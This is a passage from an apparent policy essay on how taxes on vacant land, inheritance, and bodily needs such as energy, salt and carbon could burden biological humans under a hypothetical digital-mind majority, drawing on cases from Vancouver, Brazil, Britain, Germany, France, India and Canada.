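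Some of Posner and Weyl's readers worried that rich people would torment poorer enemies by buying things those enemies love, such as family jewellery. Posner and Weyl reply that such things should seldom change hands, so the tax on them would be very low and owners could protect them by declaring a high price. The same approach could protect human homes. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the owner in the example could declare $1 million and rule out a sale for $1,000 a year. But Posner and Weyl put most housing in the middle of their range of rates and recommend high rates for urban land that developers want to combine, where human owners would most need low rates.

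If land prices doubled every three weeks in a very fast economy, a price declared today would be a quarter of the market price in six weeks. Posner and Weyl would let owners change their prices at any time and expect software to suggest the figures, so human owners would need programs that could keep up with the buyers' programs. Posner and Weyl would also give owners a few months to move out. After three months, a similar home would cost about 20 times as much, so a seller who was paid only on leaving could not afford one.

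## Taxes on vacant and underused land

A vacancy tax is an extra charge on owners who leave property empty or underuse it, whereas a land value tax is the same whether or not the land is used. Owners can avoid a vacancy tax by changing how they use the property, so it costs the most for those who can't or won't. Who they are depends mainly on how the law defines use.

### How the law decides that a home is empty

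Vancouver has taxed empty homes since 2017. According to the City of Vancouver's *2025 Empty Homes Tax Annual Report* (2025), every owner of residential property must declare each year how they used it. A home must be someone's main residence, or rented out, for at least six months of the year. Otherwise the owner owes 3 per cent of its assessed value, unless one of 11 exemptions applies. The average vacant property is assessed at about 2 million Canadian dollars, so the tax on it is about $60,000 a year.

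In 2024, 4,697 homes failed the six-month test, but 3,718 were exempt, mostly because they had just changed hands or were under renovation. The city counted the other 979 as vacant. The owners of 522 of these had simply not sent in a declaration, and some may have been living there. Over the following year the city upheld 700 of the 838 complaints it decided, most of them from owners who had failed to declare.

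New homes that a developer has not yet sold are also exempt, but only in developments of at least five homes. A developer with an empty new flat worth $1.25 million therefore owes $37,500 a year on it if the block has four homes, but nothing if it has five. In *Maintaining the Fairness & Effectiveness of the Empty Homes Tax* (City of Vancouver, 2026), staff proposed lowering the threshold to two homes. Some councillors want a stricter tax. Jäger (2026) reports in *Vancouver city council narrowly opts to delay vote* that a motion in December would have raised the main rate to 9 per cent by 2030 and charged 1 per cent on unsold new homes. The council voted six to four to have staff study the motion first.

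Other governments define idleness differently:

| Place | What pays the tax | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | Homes not lived in or rented out for six months | 3% of assessed value |
| British Columbia | Homes that fail a similar test, in designated areas | In 2026, 3% for foreign owners and 1% for most Canadians |
| France | Unfurnished homes empty for a year, where housing is short | 17% of official rental value, then 34% from the second year |
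| Washington, DC | Empty buildings | 5% of assessed value, or 10% if blighted |
| Ireland | Serviced land zoned for housing but not developed | 3% of market value |
| Canada (2022 to 2024) | Vacant or underused homes, mainly those of foreign owners | 1% of value |

The French rates apply to a year's rent, not to the price of the home. If a home rents for 4 per cent of its price, a 34 per cent tax comes to less than 1.4 per cent of the price. A furnished second home does not count as vacant in France, though its owner pays a different tax. Washington taxes most homes at 0.85 per cent. Its higher rate for vacant property applies to an empty house but not to an empty lot, because the vacant class covers only land with a building on it.

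Ireland's tax can apply to a field where a farmer is growing crops if the council has zoned it for housing and roads, water and sewers are within reach. After farmers protested, the government let them ask for rezoning and claim relief in the meantime. Houses subject to the ordinary property tax are exempt, along with their gardens.

In British Columbia the definition of use also depends on who owns the home. "Untaxed worldwide earners", broadly households that report most of their income abroad, generally cannot claim the exemption for living in their own home. They also pay the foreign owners' rate, which will rise to 4 per cent in 2027 according to the Government of British Columbia's *Tax rates for the speculation and vacancy tax*. That increase may not happen, because the party that won the October 2026 election promised no tax rises, according to The Canadian Press' *Some of the election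 promises from B.C.'s incoming Conservative government* (2026). Canada's federal tax made a similar distinction. Under the Government of Canada's *Underused Housing Tax Act* (2022), most citizens and permanent residents were "excluded owners", who owed nothing however long their homes stood empty.

### Do these taxes fill empty homes?

The best evidence comes from France. Many of Vancouver's campaigners wanted to copy its vacancy taxes, according to CLAIR, a Japanese local-government association. In 1999 France began to tax homes that had been empty for at least two years in large urban areas with housing shortages. The rate started at 10 per cent of the official rental value and rose to 15 per cent. *The Impact of Taxing Vacancy on Housing Markets* (Mariona Segú, 2020) compared how vacancy changed in places with and without the tax, and estimated that the tax cut the vacancy rate by 13 per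 cent between 1997 and 2001, mostly by reducing long-term vacancy. A cut of that size would lower a vacancy rate of 8 per cent to about 7 per cent.

Segú's method assumes that, without the tax, vacancy would have followed the same trend in the taxed and untaxed places. This may not hold, because the government chose to tax areas where housing was already scarce. Still, most of the homes that came back into use became main residences, as the government intended.

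Vancouver's official figures show a larger change but are weaker evidence, because they include no comparison with places without the tax. The share of homes that the city counts as vacant fell from 1.18 per cent in 2017 to 0.49 per cent in 2024. *Vancouver empty homes tax generates $24.8M for affordable housing* (Jäger, 2026) puts it at 0.46 per cent in 2025. The City of Vancouver concedes that the tax's effect is hard to separate from those of immigration, building costs and many other factors. According to the reference page *Vancouver's Empty Homes Tax*, the city's data and independent evaluation differ on the size of the effect. Of the 1,073 homes vacant in 2023, about half were occupied the next year and 479 were still vacant.

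A tax on underused homes requires checking how people use them, which can cost nearly as much as the tax raises. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Estimated revenues from the Underused Housing Tax* (2024) forecast that Canada's federal tax would raise $131.7 million in 2023–24. Western Standard reports that it raised only $81.5 million in all and cost $74.5 million to run, with 351 employees. According to Mondaq, the government expected to gain $30 million a year by abolishing it. Parliament ended the tax from 2025 onwards through the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026). The cost of enforcement gives residents some protection against intrusive checks, but cheap AI inspectors could remove that protection.

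### Brazil's route from a higher tax to compulsory purchase

All these taxes let an owner keep an idle property for as long as they can pay. A tax that rises every year limits how long they can do this. British Columbia's former governing party proposed a mild version before it lost the election. It would have charged 2 per cent on finished but unsold flats, rising by one percentage point for each further year they stayed unsold (Depner, 2026, *B.C.'s Eby says NDP would tax new, unsold condos*). Brazil's version is much steeper and can end with the city taking the land.

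Article 182 of Brazil's 1988 constitution allows cities to act against owners of urban land that is unbuilt, underused or unused. The City Statute, a federal law of 2001, sets out three steps that must come in order:

1. The city orders the owner to subdivide, build on or use the land, and records the order in the land registry. The owner gets at least a year to submit a project, and at least two years after its approval to begin work. The order also binds anyone who buys the land later.
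2. If the owner misses a deadline, the city raises the yearly property tax for five years running. Each year's rate can be up to twice the previous one, with a maximum of 15 per cent. The city may not grant exemptions or amnesties.
3. If the owner has still not complied after five years, the city may expropriate the land and pay in public bonds. Otherwise it goes on charging the highest rate until the owner complies.

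Suppose a plot has an official value of 1 million reais and is normally taxed at 1 per cent a year. At the fastest pace the law allows, the rate rises to 2, 4, 8, 15 and 15 per cent, so the owner pays 440,000 reais over five years. The city then pays for the plot with bonds that have a face value of 1 million reais, which it repays in equal yearly instalments over up to ten years, with 6 per cent interest and protection against inflation. If investors want a 10 per cent return after inflation, ten-year bonds are worth about 835,000 reais. Subtracting the tax leaves the owner with about 395,000 reais.

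The owner loses even more if the official value is below the market price, because the statute bases compensation on the value used for property tax and excludes lost profits. If the same plot would sell for 2 million reais, the owner ends up with about a fifth of its market value. The city has five years to put the land to proper use, which it may do by selling it to a private developer. Each step is lawful, and together they come close to expropriation by taxation, although the owner can stop the process at any point by building.

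Few cities have gone far along this route. Rosana Denaldi and colleagues (2015) surveyed Brazil's larger cities for the Ministry of Justice and found eight that had issued orders to owners. Only two of them, Maringá and São Bernardo do Campo, had charged the rising tax, and none had paid for land with bonds. São Paulo has since begun charging the tax. The last step is difficult partly because the federal Senate must approve the bonds in advance, and for many years it barred cities from issuing new ones except to refinance old debt. This history suggests that a national check on local governments can matter more than the wording of the local tax, but a national digital majority would control that check too.

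Cities have more freedom to define underused land, because the statute applies the term to land whose use falls below a minimum set in the city's master plan or in laws based on it. Cities usually measure use by dividing floor area by plot area. A 150-square-metre house on a 1,000-square-metre plot has a ratio of 0.15, so the plot is not underused if the minimum is 0.1. If the council raised the minimum to 0.5, it could order the owner to build another 350 square metres, and could start the five-year tax increase if the owner refused.

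### When would a garden count as idle?

Nearly all the laws described here count gardens, farms and parks as land in use, except mainly for zoned farmland in Ireland. Such places would count as idle if legislators measured use by output per hectare. Some laws already measure how intensively people use land, but no government has proposed an output test on behalf of digital minds, so what follows is inference.

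Brazil's rural land tax, in its present form since 1996, sets the rate by farm size and the share of usable land in use. For a farm of more than 5,000 hectares, the rate is 0.45 per cent of the value of the bare land if more than 80 per cent of the usable land is in use, and 20 per cent if 30 per cent or less is in use. For a farm of up to 50 hectares, the rates range from 0.03 to 1 per cent. Grazing land counts fully as in use only if it carries enough animals for its region, so an owner with too few cattle can owe more on the same pasture. The calculation excludes land that the owner must conserve under environmental law.

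At an accurate valuation, the 20 per cent rate would take about four fifths of the land's value. But owners declare their own figures for value and use, and the tax has raised very little. Brazil's land-reform law also allows the government to expropriate a large farm, again for bonds, if its output per hectare is below an official minimum. For decades those minimums were based on farm census data from 1975, and landowners' organisations resisted updating them. If a government based the minimum on the best automated farm, most human farmers would fall short.

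Farmland elsewhere usually gets favourable treatment. All 50 American states have some form of preferential assessment, which, like Virginia's rules, taxes farmland on its value in its current use. Many extend this to forests or open land, and some lower the tax on land whose owner has given up the right to build on it. A 1 per cent tax on 100 acres in Northern Virginia would come to $4,500 a year at the average American farm price, and $2.8 million at the median price of local data-centre land. A legislature could therefore force the owners of most such farms to sell by repealing the preference, without a new tax on underuse.

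Even these preferences can depend on output. New Jersey requires at least five acres of farmland and, for the first five, sales of at least $1,000 a year. A hobby farmer can meet that with hay or firewood, but a standard based on computing would be much harder to meet. An acre of maize that yields 180 bushels at $4.50 each brings in $810 a year. A data centre using one megawatt per acre would earn about $2.3 million per acre at the average American lease rate, more than 2,800 times as much. A rule requiring land to earn even 1 per cent of that would classify the maize field as idle, along with most gardens and parks.

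Such a rule would make sense only where someone could build a data centre. Ireland taxes undeveloped land only if services are available, and a similar condition for computing would exempt plots with no spare electricity nearby, which is currently most of them. Owners of the other plots could escape the tax by leasing them to a digital firm, and some would become rich. Displaced owners could end up poorer in absolute terms if the deadline forced many of them to sell at once, or if few firms bid and those firms knew the owner could not wait.

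Definitions of vacancy based on residence would protect biological humans. A person meets Vancouver's test by living at home for half the year, however little the property produces. A digital mind that bought the same house as an investment could meet it only by finding a human tenant, unless the law counted running on a server in the house as living there. If digital investors left homes empty, such a tax would push them to sell or to rent to humans. A tax on firms that hoard undeveloped sites with power connections would also help humans, because developing those sites first would reduce demand for land where people live.

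## Taxes charged at death

Owners cannot avoid a tax on death by using their property differently, as they can with a vacancy tax, but only owners who die ever pay one. An estate tax falls on everything a dead person leaves, while an inheritance tax falls on what each heir receives. (Britain's inheritance tax is really an estate tax.)

Taxes charged at death apply only when a death transfers property to somebody else. Britain's *Finance Act 1894*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, charged estate duty on property "which passes on the death of such person". When a shareholder dies, the company keeps its factories and land, and the tax applies to the shares. Humans therefore cannot escape the tax simply by putting their property into a company, but no tax is ever due if the shareholders, like the company, never die.

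### What three deaths leave

If the government takes a fraction τ of a family's wealth every *N* years, the family ends up with as much as if it had paid a yearly charge of

a = 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/N).

A 40 per cent tax every 30 years is equivalent to a tax of about 1.7 per cent a year. After three deaths, a family that pays it has 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 per cent of what it would have had without the tax. The table compares this family with an owner who never dies, also starts with $1 million and earns the same returns. Growth is measured after each owner's spending.

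| Yearly growth | Undying owner after 90 years | Family after three deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 million | $216,000 |
| 1.7% | $4.6 million | $985,000 |
| 3% | $14.3 million | $3.1 million |
| 5% | $80.7 million | $17.4 million |

If wealth grows by more than about 1.7 per cent a year, the family loses only in relative terms, and its great-grandchildren are richer than the first owner was.

Land is different because its quantity is fixed. If each generation spends all the rent and has to sell land to pay a 40 percent tax at death, a farm of 100 acres shrinks to 60, then 36, then 21.6. Higher land prices do not reduce the acreage sold, because the tax rises with them, though the last 21.6 acres may earn more rent than the original 100 did. A buyer that never dies could accumulate the land each generation sells.

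The law would have to define whether a digital mind ever dies. If somebody deletes a running copy and starts another from a saved file, a court could treat the two as one person, in which case no property would pass to anyone and no tax would be due. It could also treat the second as the heir of the first, and the inheritance could then be taxed. No government has had to decide this, but a legislature elected by digital minds would have a reason to treat the copies as one person, because its voters would then avoid the tax.

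### Owners that never die

Medieval English lords had the same problem with monasteries. When a landholder died, the heir owed the lord a payment, and if the heir was a child, the lord could take the profits of the land for years. A monastery never died, so each gift of land to the Church permanently ended this income. Lawyers called this mortmain, or "dead hand". A statute of 1279 banned such gifts and let the lord seize the land, although the Crown later sold exemptions. The modern equivalent would be a ban on digital owners buying land, which would have much the same drawbacks as the ban on sales that Korinek and Stiglitz considered.

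In 1885 Hugh Childers, the chancellor of the exchequer, proposed a yearly tax on corporations. "Corporations are immortal," he told the House of Commons, according to Hansard, the record of its debates, and should not escape a tax that mortals pay. The corporation duty took 5 per cent of the yearly income from their property. Childers worked out that if a corporation could die, its successor would owe 13 per cent of the property's value, the rate for an heir unrelated to the dead owner. A child would have owed 3 per cent. If the property earned 4 per cent a year, the duty came to 0.2 per cent of its value annually, or about 6 per cent over 30 years, which is between those two rates.

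Childers expected only £150,000 from the duty, about 1 per cent of that year's deficit. The exemptions listed in the Irish Statute Book covered churches, charities, schools, friendly societies and property that a body had bought with donations in the previous 30 years. Trading companies were also exempt because, as a Treasury minister explained in Hansard, their property already bore death duties when it changed hands at a death. That made sense when every shareholder was human, but the same exemption would free a company whose shareholders were all digital. The Spectator reported that the duty survived a change of government within months. It was still in force when an MP suggested in Hansard (1940) that bodies outside trade should pay death duty every 15 years, as if a death had occurred.

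Germany has such a tax. A German foundation has no members or shareholders, according to the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Steuerliche Rahmenbedingungen bei der Überführung von Unternehmen in Unternehmensstiftungen*, 2019), so a family can put a firm into one and live on its profits forever. A 1974 law introduced a substitute inheritance tax, charged every 30 years, on foundations that mainly benefit a family. Its purpose was to stop their wealth escaping inheritance tax for generations, according to a court ruling published by IPRspr. StiftungsBrief's *Erbersatzsteuer auch für nicht rechtsfähige Familienstiftungen* (2016) describes the tax as a fictitious change of generation.

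The calculation assumes that two children have inherited. Each child has an allowance of €400,000, so a foundation worth €10 million pays tax on €9.2 million. The rate is 19 per cent, which is the rate for half that sum, so the foundation owes about €1.75 million. The rate for the largest fortunes is 30 per cent. Foundations can pay in up to 30 yearly instalments at 5.5 per cent interest, according to Verwaltungsportal Hessen's *Anleitung zur Steuererklärung*, an official guide from 2013. In this example, that would be roughly €120,000 a year. A foundation that owns a business may owe much less, because Germany exempts at least 85 per cent of qualifying business property in many cases. At a hearing in October 2026, the Constitutional Court considered whether heirs to firms pay too little, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Diese Regelungen der Erbschaftsteuer kommen auf den Prüfstand* (2026).

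Britain taxes many family trusts every ten years for a similar reason. Trustees can hold property for generations without any of it passing at a death. The charge is at most 6 per cent of the value above a threshold, normally £325,000. Someone who sets up such a trust while alive usually also pays 20 per cent of any value above the threshold at the start.

| Tax | Rate | Approximate yearly equivalent |
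|---|---|---|
| Death tax in the example | 40% every 30 years | 1.7% of capital |
| German family foundations, top rate | 30% every 30 years | 1.2% |
| British trusts, highest ten-year charge | 6% every 10 years | 0.6% |
| Corporation duty of 1885 | 5% of yearly income | 0.2% if property earns 4% |

Governments can thus tax owners who never die, and none of these methods is technically difficult. A digital majority could treat humans and digital minds alike by charging every owner 40 per cent once every 30 years. It would have to specify calendar years, because a typical em in Hanson's scenario lives through 30 years in 11 days, and a charge every 11 days would ruin digital owners rather than humans.

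The exemptions are a bigger obstacle. *Fakten um GmgV und Erb(ersatz)besteuerung*, a German lobby paper, points out that the 30-year tax applies only to foundations and associations that benefit a family. The foundation that owns the optics firm Carl Zeiss and the association that owns the car-parts maker Mahle don't pay it. A digital mind could likewise own a fortune without belonging to anything like a family foundation.

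Germany is now debating a case closer to that one. In February 2026 two federal ministries proposed a new kind of company whose members could never take out its profits or assets. BMJV/BMF's *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) includes a periodic substitute inheritance tax, on the ground that wealth locked inside the company no longer passes from one generation of members to the next. The lobby paper objects that nobody inherits this wealth, so the charge would be a wealth tax on one legal form, and probably unconstitutional. In July Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues (2026) were still asking parliament to create this kind of company, in the motion *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen*. If a state tried to tax an autonomous AI firm that reinvested everything in this way, the firm's lawyers could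 raise the same objection.

### Did death duties break up the British estates?

In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of Britain's farmland and let it to tenants. Many of those estates were gone or much smaller by the mid-twentieth century. Their owners often blamed death duties, though the timing only partly supports this.

Farm incomes fell first. Cheap grain from North America more than halved the price of wheat between the late 1870s and 1894, and English farm rents dropped by about a quarter on average, with much larger falls in the grain-growing east. Heirs paid very little death duty on land when this began. Childers told the Commons in 1885 that land was exempt from one of the main duties, and that the other taxed heirs only on the value of having the land for life, even if they could sell it outright. In 1853 Parliament had expected the second duty to raise £2 million a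 year, but it had never raised more than £850,000.

The estate duty of 1894 taxed land at its full value, but the top rate was 8 per cent, on estates above £1 million. If land earned 3 per cent of its price in rent each year and an owner died every 30 years, the duty cost the largest estates about 9 per cent of their rent, far less than the fall in farm incomes had. On the same assumptions, the top rate of 20 per cent in 1914 took about 22 per cent of rent, and the top rate of 40 per cent in 1919 took about 44 per cent. A family paying the 1919 rate out of rent alone would have struggled to keep its land, but that rate applied only to estates above £2 million, and most landowners paid less.

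The First World War brought some of these charges forward. If an owner and then the heir died within a few years, the family could owe duty twice, and two charges of 20 per cent leave 64 per cent of an estate. In 1914 Parliament reduced duty on the property of men killed in the war and on land that passed twice within five years. Double deaths can explain why particular families sold, but they can hardly explain sales across the whole country.

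Land sales peaked just after the war. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921, though later historians have disputed this as too high. Many of the buyers were the farms' tenants. Owner-occupiers held about 11 per cent of the farmland in England and Wales in 1914 and more than a third by 1927. Land prices were high at the time, and government bonds paid about 5 per cent. An owner who sold land worth £100,000 that earned £3,000 a year could buy bonds that earned £5,000, so many owners had good reason to sell even without a tax bill. Those who sold before farm prices collapsed in 1921 did well.

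Death duties therefore look like one cause among several, weak before 1914 and much stronger later. After the Second World War the top rate rose to 80 per cent, though farmland received a large discount. Biological humans who own land might see rents rise instead of fall. Higher rents would make the tax easier to pay, but higher land prices would also increase the amount due.

### British farmland since April 2026

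Until recently, British farmland could usually pass to an heir free of inheritance tax, whatever its value. The government planned to limit full relief to £1 million of farm and business property per owner. After protests, it raised the limit to £2.5 million in December 2025, and the new rules took effect on 6 April 2026 (Withers, *Relief capped*, 2026).

Above £2.5 million, half the value is exempt, so the usual 40 per cent rate becomes 20 per cent. *What are the changes to agricultural property relief*, the government's explanation, adds that a surviving spouse can use any allowance the first spouse left unused. With each spouse's ordinary £325,000 threshold, a couple can pass on a farm worth £5.65 million free of tax. Heirs who owe tax can pay it in ten yearly instalments without interest. Trusts also get a £2.5 million allowance, according to *Changes to agricultural property relief and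 business property relief* (2026).

Suppose a single owner leaves a farm worth £5 million and nothing else. Half of the £2.5 million above the allowance is taxable, and subtracting £325,000 leaves £925,000. The tax is £370,000, or £37,000 a year for ten years. If the farm earns 1 per cent of its value, or £50,000 a year, the heirs can just about pay this if they have other income. Spread over 30 years, the bill equals about 0.25 per cent of the farm's value a year.

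The government expects at most 185 estates with farmland to pay more in 2026–27, and 85 per cent of estates claiming the relief to pay nothing extra. A high threshold can protect most owners while the tax reaches the largest estates. But it protects fewer acres if land prices rise faster than the threshold, as they might if digital firms wanted the land.

Owners can also give farmland away, and the gift escapes the tax if they live for another seven years. This is less useful to a retired human who lives on the rent, because they would have to give up the rent too.

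### Inheritance when the rich may not die

Trammell and Patel expect inheritance to matter much more once machines do the work. Today, young people without rich parents can save from their wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents have and what fraction they pass on, and a family that spent its fortune couldn't earn another. They would tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a payment to every child.

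The argument for taxing people at death is that it should discourage saving less than taxing the living would. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. If the revenue paid for small inheritances, it would stay among humans and protect those who would otherwise start with nothing. But a payment to every new digital mind would reward copying, just as an equal dividend would.

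Full automation might come with medicine that stops the very rich from dying, and AIs that own capital need not die at all. An inheritance tax would then raise little from the fortunes it was meant to limit. Trammell and Patel mention the possibility of ancestors who never die, but their case for the tax depends on deaths. The tax would also give people a strong incentive to move their wealth into entities that don't die, and a higher rate would strengthen that incentive. A yearly wealth tax would avoid both problems.

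This objection means that inheritance tax cannot limit digital fortunes, but humans who still die would continue to owe it. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, which would apply to owners who never die as well. American foundations already have to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel expect returns in an automated economy to be many times higher, so such a low minimum would hardly slow the growth of anyone's wealth.

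Longer human lives would postpone the next tax bill, but once lifespans stopped rising, families would be taxed as often as before. If everyone lives to 80 and has children at 30, the parent dies 30 years before the child. If everyone lives to 150 and still has children at 30, the gap is still 30 years, and the heir inherits at 120. Families can be taxed less often by having children later or by leaving property to younger descendants. If property passes to a new owner every 90 years instead of every 30, a 40 per cent tax costs about 0.6 per cent a year instead of 1.7, though a government could remove this saving by taxing bequests that skip a generation.

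If a treatment stopped humans from ageing, accidents would still kill some of them. At a death rate of one in a thousand a year, a 40 per cent tax at death would cost owners an average of 0.04 per cent of their wealth a year, and the difference between human and digital owners would almost disappear. But some people might refuse the treatment or be unable to afford it. They would still die of old age, so the tax would cost them and their heirs much more on average.

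## Taxes on the energy, land and carbon that bodies use

A government could tax what keeps bodies alive by taxing energy, farmland or greenhouse gases. A forum commenter has also suggested taxing atoms. Humans would pay such taxes continually because they have to eat every day, whereas an inheritance tax reaches a family perhaps once in thirty years. Even if the law treated everyone alike, humans might pay a much larger share of their income than digital minds.

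### What a body needs

A diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day supplies about 10 million joules, or an average of 116 watts. Growing, processing, transporting and cooking the food takes several times as much energy. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2011 that the food chain accounts for about 30 per cent of the world's energy use.

| One person's needs | World average |
|---|---|
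| Energy in food | 116 watts |
| Energy used to produce and prepare food | 400 to 700 watts |
| All energy use | 2,400 watts (9,000 in the United States) |
| Farmland | 0.6 hectares, of which 0.2 are cropland |
| Emissions from food | 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year |

Of the resources a human body uses, land is the expensive one. A solar farm on 0.2 hectares would produce about 20,000 watts on average, more than 170 times the energy in one person's food. Digital minds that ran on solar power would therefore have a reason to bid for cropland, though much of the world's pasture is too remote or steep to interest them.

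Emissions accounts leave out the carbon dioxide that people exhale, roughly 300 kilograms each a year. Crops took that carbon out of the air shortly before people ate it, so breathing only puts it back. The accounts do count the fuel that farmers burn, and the methane from cattle, because methane warms the climate far more than the carbon dioxide that the grass absorbed. A tax on breathing would have no climate purpose, and it would raise only about $6 per person a year at the current average carbon price, which is nearly $21 a tonne according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026).

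### Comparing a human with a chip

Nvidia's H100, a chip on which many AI companies trained their models in 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts, and its Blackwell successors draw 1,000 or more. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about 120,000 watts, as much power as a thousand people get from food.

Nobody has agreed how much hardware makes one digital mind, so these figures can't establish how much energy one uses compared with a human. If a hundred minds shared a 1,000-watt chip, each would use 10 watts, less than a tenth of the power in a human diet. If one mind needed the whole rack, it would use as much power as a thousand human diets provide. A mind that runs faster uses more power but thinks more in a day, which further complicates the comparison. Even if people agreed on the engineering, they could still disagree about whether to compare the work done, the experience lived or the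 number of persons.

Sam Altman made such a comparison in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when an interviewer asked about the electricity that AI uses. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). At 116 watts, that food contains about 20 megawatt-hours. An average person's total energy use over 20 years is about 420 megawatt-hours. Researchers have estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, took about 1,300 megawatt-hours, enough to feed more than 60 people for 20 years or to cover the total energy use of three. Later models have needed far more, but each training run serves millions of users, so the energy per user is much smaller than these totals.

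Altman thought it fairer to compare the energy that a trained AI and a grown human use to answer a question, and said that AI had probably caught up on that measure. In June 2025 he put a ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a human body running at 116 watts uses in about 11 seconds. By that figure, AI uses less energy on any question that takes a person longer than 11 seconds, although the figure predates GPT-5 and harder queries use more. For tax, the comparison leaves out an important point, which is that asking a chatbot instead of a person doesn't save the person's 116 watts, because the person goes on eating. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. Altman was defending AI's electricity use and did not propose taxing the energy used to raise people.

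### One rate, different burdens

A human can insulate a house or eat less beef, but can't halve a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day for long. A digital mind might move to more efficient chips, run more slowly or pause. Under the inverse-elasticity rule, taxes should be higher on goods whose use falls least when their price rises, which is a reason to tax human necessities more heavily. Even at a single rate, people who can't cut their use pay more than those who can.

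In an invented example, a human and a digital mind each have an income of $10,000 a year and use 12,000 kilowatt-hours. The government introduces an energy tax of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The human cuts back to 10,000 and the digital mind to 6,000. A rich human with an income of $200,000 uses 50,000. The table shows what each pays, and the effect of refunding all the revenue in equal payments per head.

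| | Poor human | Rich human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | $2,000 | $10,000 | $1,200 |
| Tax as share of income | 20% | 5% | 12% |
| With rebate, in a society of 80 poor and 20 rich humans | Gains $1,600 | Loses $6,400 | |
| With rebate, in a society of 90 digital minds, 8 poor humans and 2 rich ones | Loses $560 | Loses $8,560 | Gains $240 |

With an equal rebate, somebody who uses *e* units pays a net tax of

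τ(e − ē),

where τ is the tax per unit and ē is the average use per head. The poor human gains in the human society because rich people push the average up to 18,000 kilowatt-hours. In the digital society the average is only 7,200, so the same person loses. If the digital minds learned to live on 600 kilowatt-hours each, the average would drop to 2,340 and the poor human would lose $1,532, or 15 per cent of income.

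An energy tax with an equal rebate could either impoverish humans or support them, depending on how much energy a typical digital mind uses. A mind that needed a whole server rack would use about a million kilowatt-hours a year and owe around $210,000 in tax. If nine in ten members of the society were such minds, the rebate would be nearly $190,000 per member, and humans could live on it very comfortably.

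### Salt taxes in France and British India

People need salt about as regularly as they need food, and governments have taxed it for centuries. Where France's royal salt tax, the *gabelle*, was highest, every 14 people over the age of eight had to buy at least one *minot* of salt a year between them, or about 3.4 kilograms each. Giommoni, Loumeau and Tabellini (2026), in *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution*, note that this was close to what an adult needed, so people could hardly avoid the tax by using less. They cite estimates that the average household in these areas paid about 13 per cent of its income in salt tax, compared with 2.5 per cent where rates were low. In Paris, salt cost more than nine times its wholesale price. The clergy and nobility were often exempt from taxes or paid less.

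Just before the French Revolution, the *gabelle*, or salt tax, made up about 12 per cent of the average commoner's taxes. Giommoni and colleagues compared municipalities on either side of the old tax borders and found more riots on the high-tax side, with the gap growing from the 1760s to the 1780s. The difference came from riots over taxes, while riots over food or work did not change at the border. Internal customs duties changed at many of the same borders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the salt tax, but it is good evidence that people rebelled against taxes of this kind. The National Assembly abolished the *gabelle* in March 1790. Napoleon later brought back a salt tax, and France kept one until the 1940s.

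British India's salt tax could also take a noticeable share of a poor family's income. One nineteenth-century critic described a labourer who earned 35 rupees a year and would owe nearly two and a half in salt tax for a family of five, about 7 per cent of his earnings. In March 1930 Gandhi wrote to the viceroy, Lord Irwin, that the salt tax was the most iniquitous tax for the poor, and then led a march to the sea at Dandi to make salt illegally. The protests won villagers near the coast permission to collect their own salt, but the tax lasted another 17 years.

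By then the salt tax was 1 rupee and 9 annas per *maund* of about 37 kilograms. The Parliament of India's *Salt Cess Bill* (1953) records revenue of 96.2 million rupees in 1945–46, or only about a quarter of a rupee for each of the country's roughly 400 million people. Indian leaders took office in 1946 and abolished the tax on 1 April 1947.

Both taxes ended when the people who paid them, or their leaders, gained control of the law. Commoners were about 98 per cent of the French population, and Indians vastly outnumbered the British. Biological humans under a digital majority would not have this advantage in numbers. They might still find allies among digital minds who thought the tax unjust or paid it themselves.

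### Carbon prices and Canada's rebate

The World Bank counts 87 carbon taxes and emissions trading systems in 2026. They cover just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and raised more than $107 billion in 2025. Few of these schemes apply to farms. At the average carbon price, a tax on all of one person's food emissions would cost about $42 a year.

Studies of rich countries mostly find that a carbon price takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones unless the government returns the money, because the poor spend more of their income on fuel and heating. In poor countries, it often takes a smaller share from poor households because the poorest families burn so little fuel.

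Canada returned most of the money from its charge on consumer fuels in quarterly payments. MoneySense's *What is the Canada Carbon Rebate?* reports that, by the government's account, eight in ten families got back more than they paid. Residents of small and rural communities received an extra 20 per cent. This supplement pays more to people who have more trouble cutting their use, and a rebate based on bodily needs would have to do something similar.

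Despite the rebate, the Government of Canada announced the end of the fuel charge and one last payment in *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025). Shiell (2025), in *What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?*, attributes the decision to a widespread belief that the carbon price was a major cause of high living costs. Sceptical voters had some basis for doubting the government's comparison, which counted cash and left out wider effects on wages and investment. But it seems clear that a payment to most households is not enough to make a tax popular. Worldwide revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20 per cent to $27 billion in 2025, largely because of Canada's decision, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

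Canada ended its consumer carbon tax and the rebate together. A digital majority could use a single budget to abolish a rebate but keep the tax, which would leave humans worse off.

### Charges on cattle and on births

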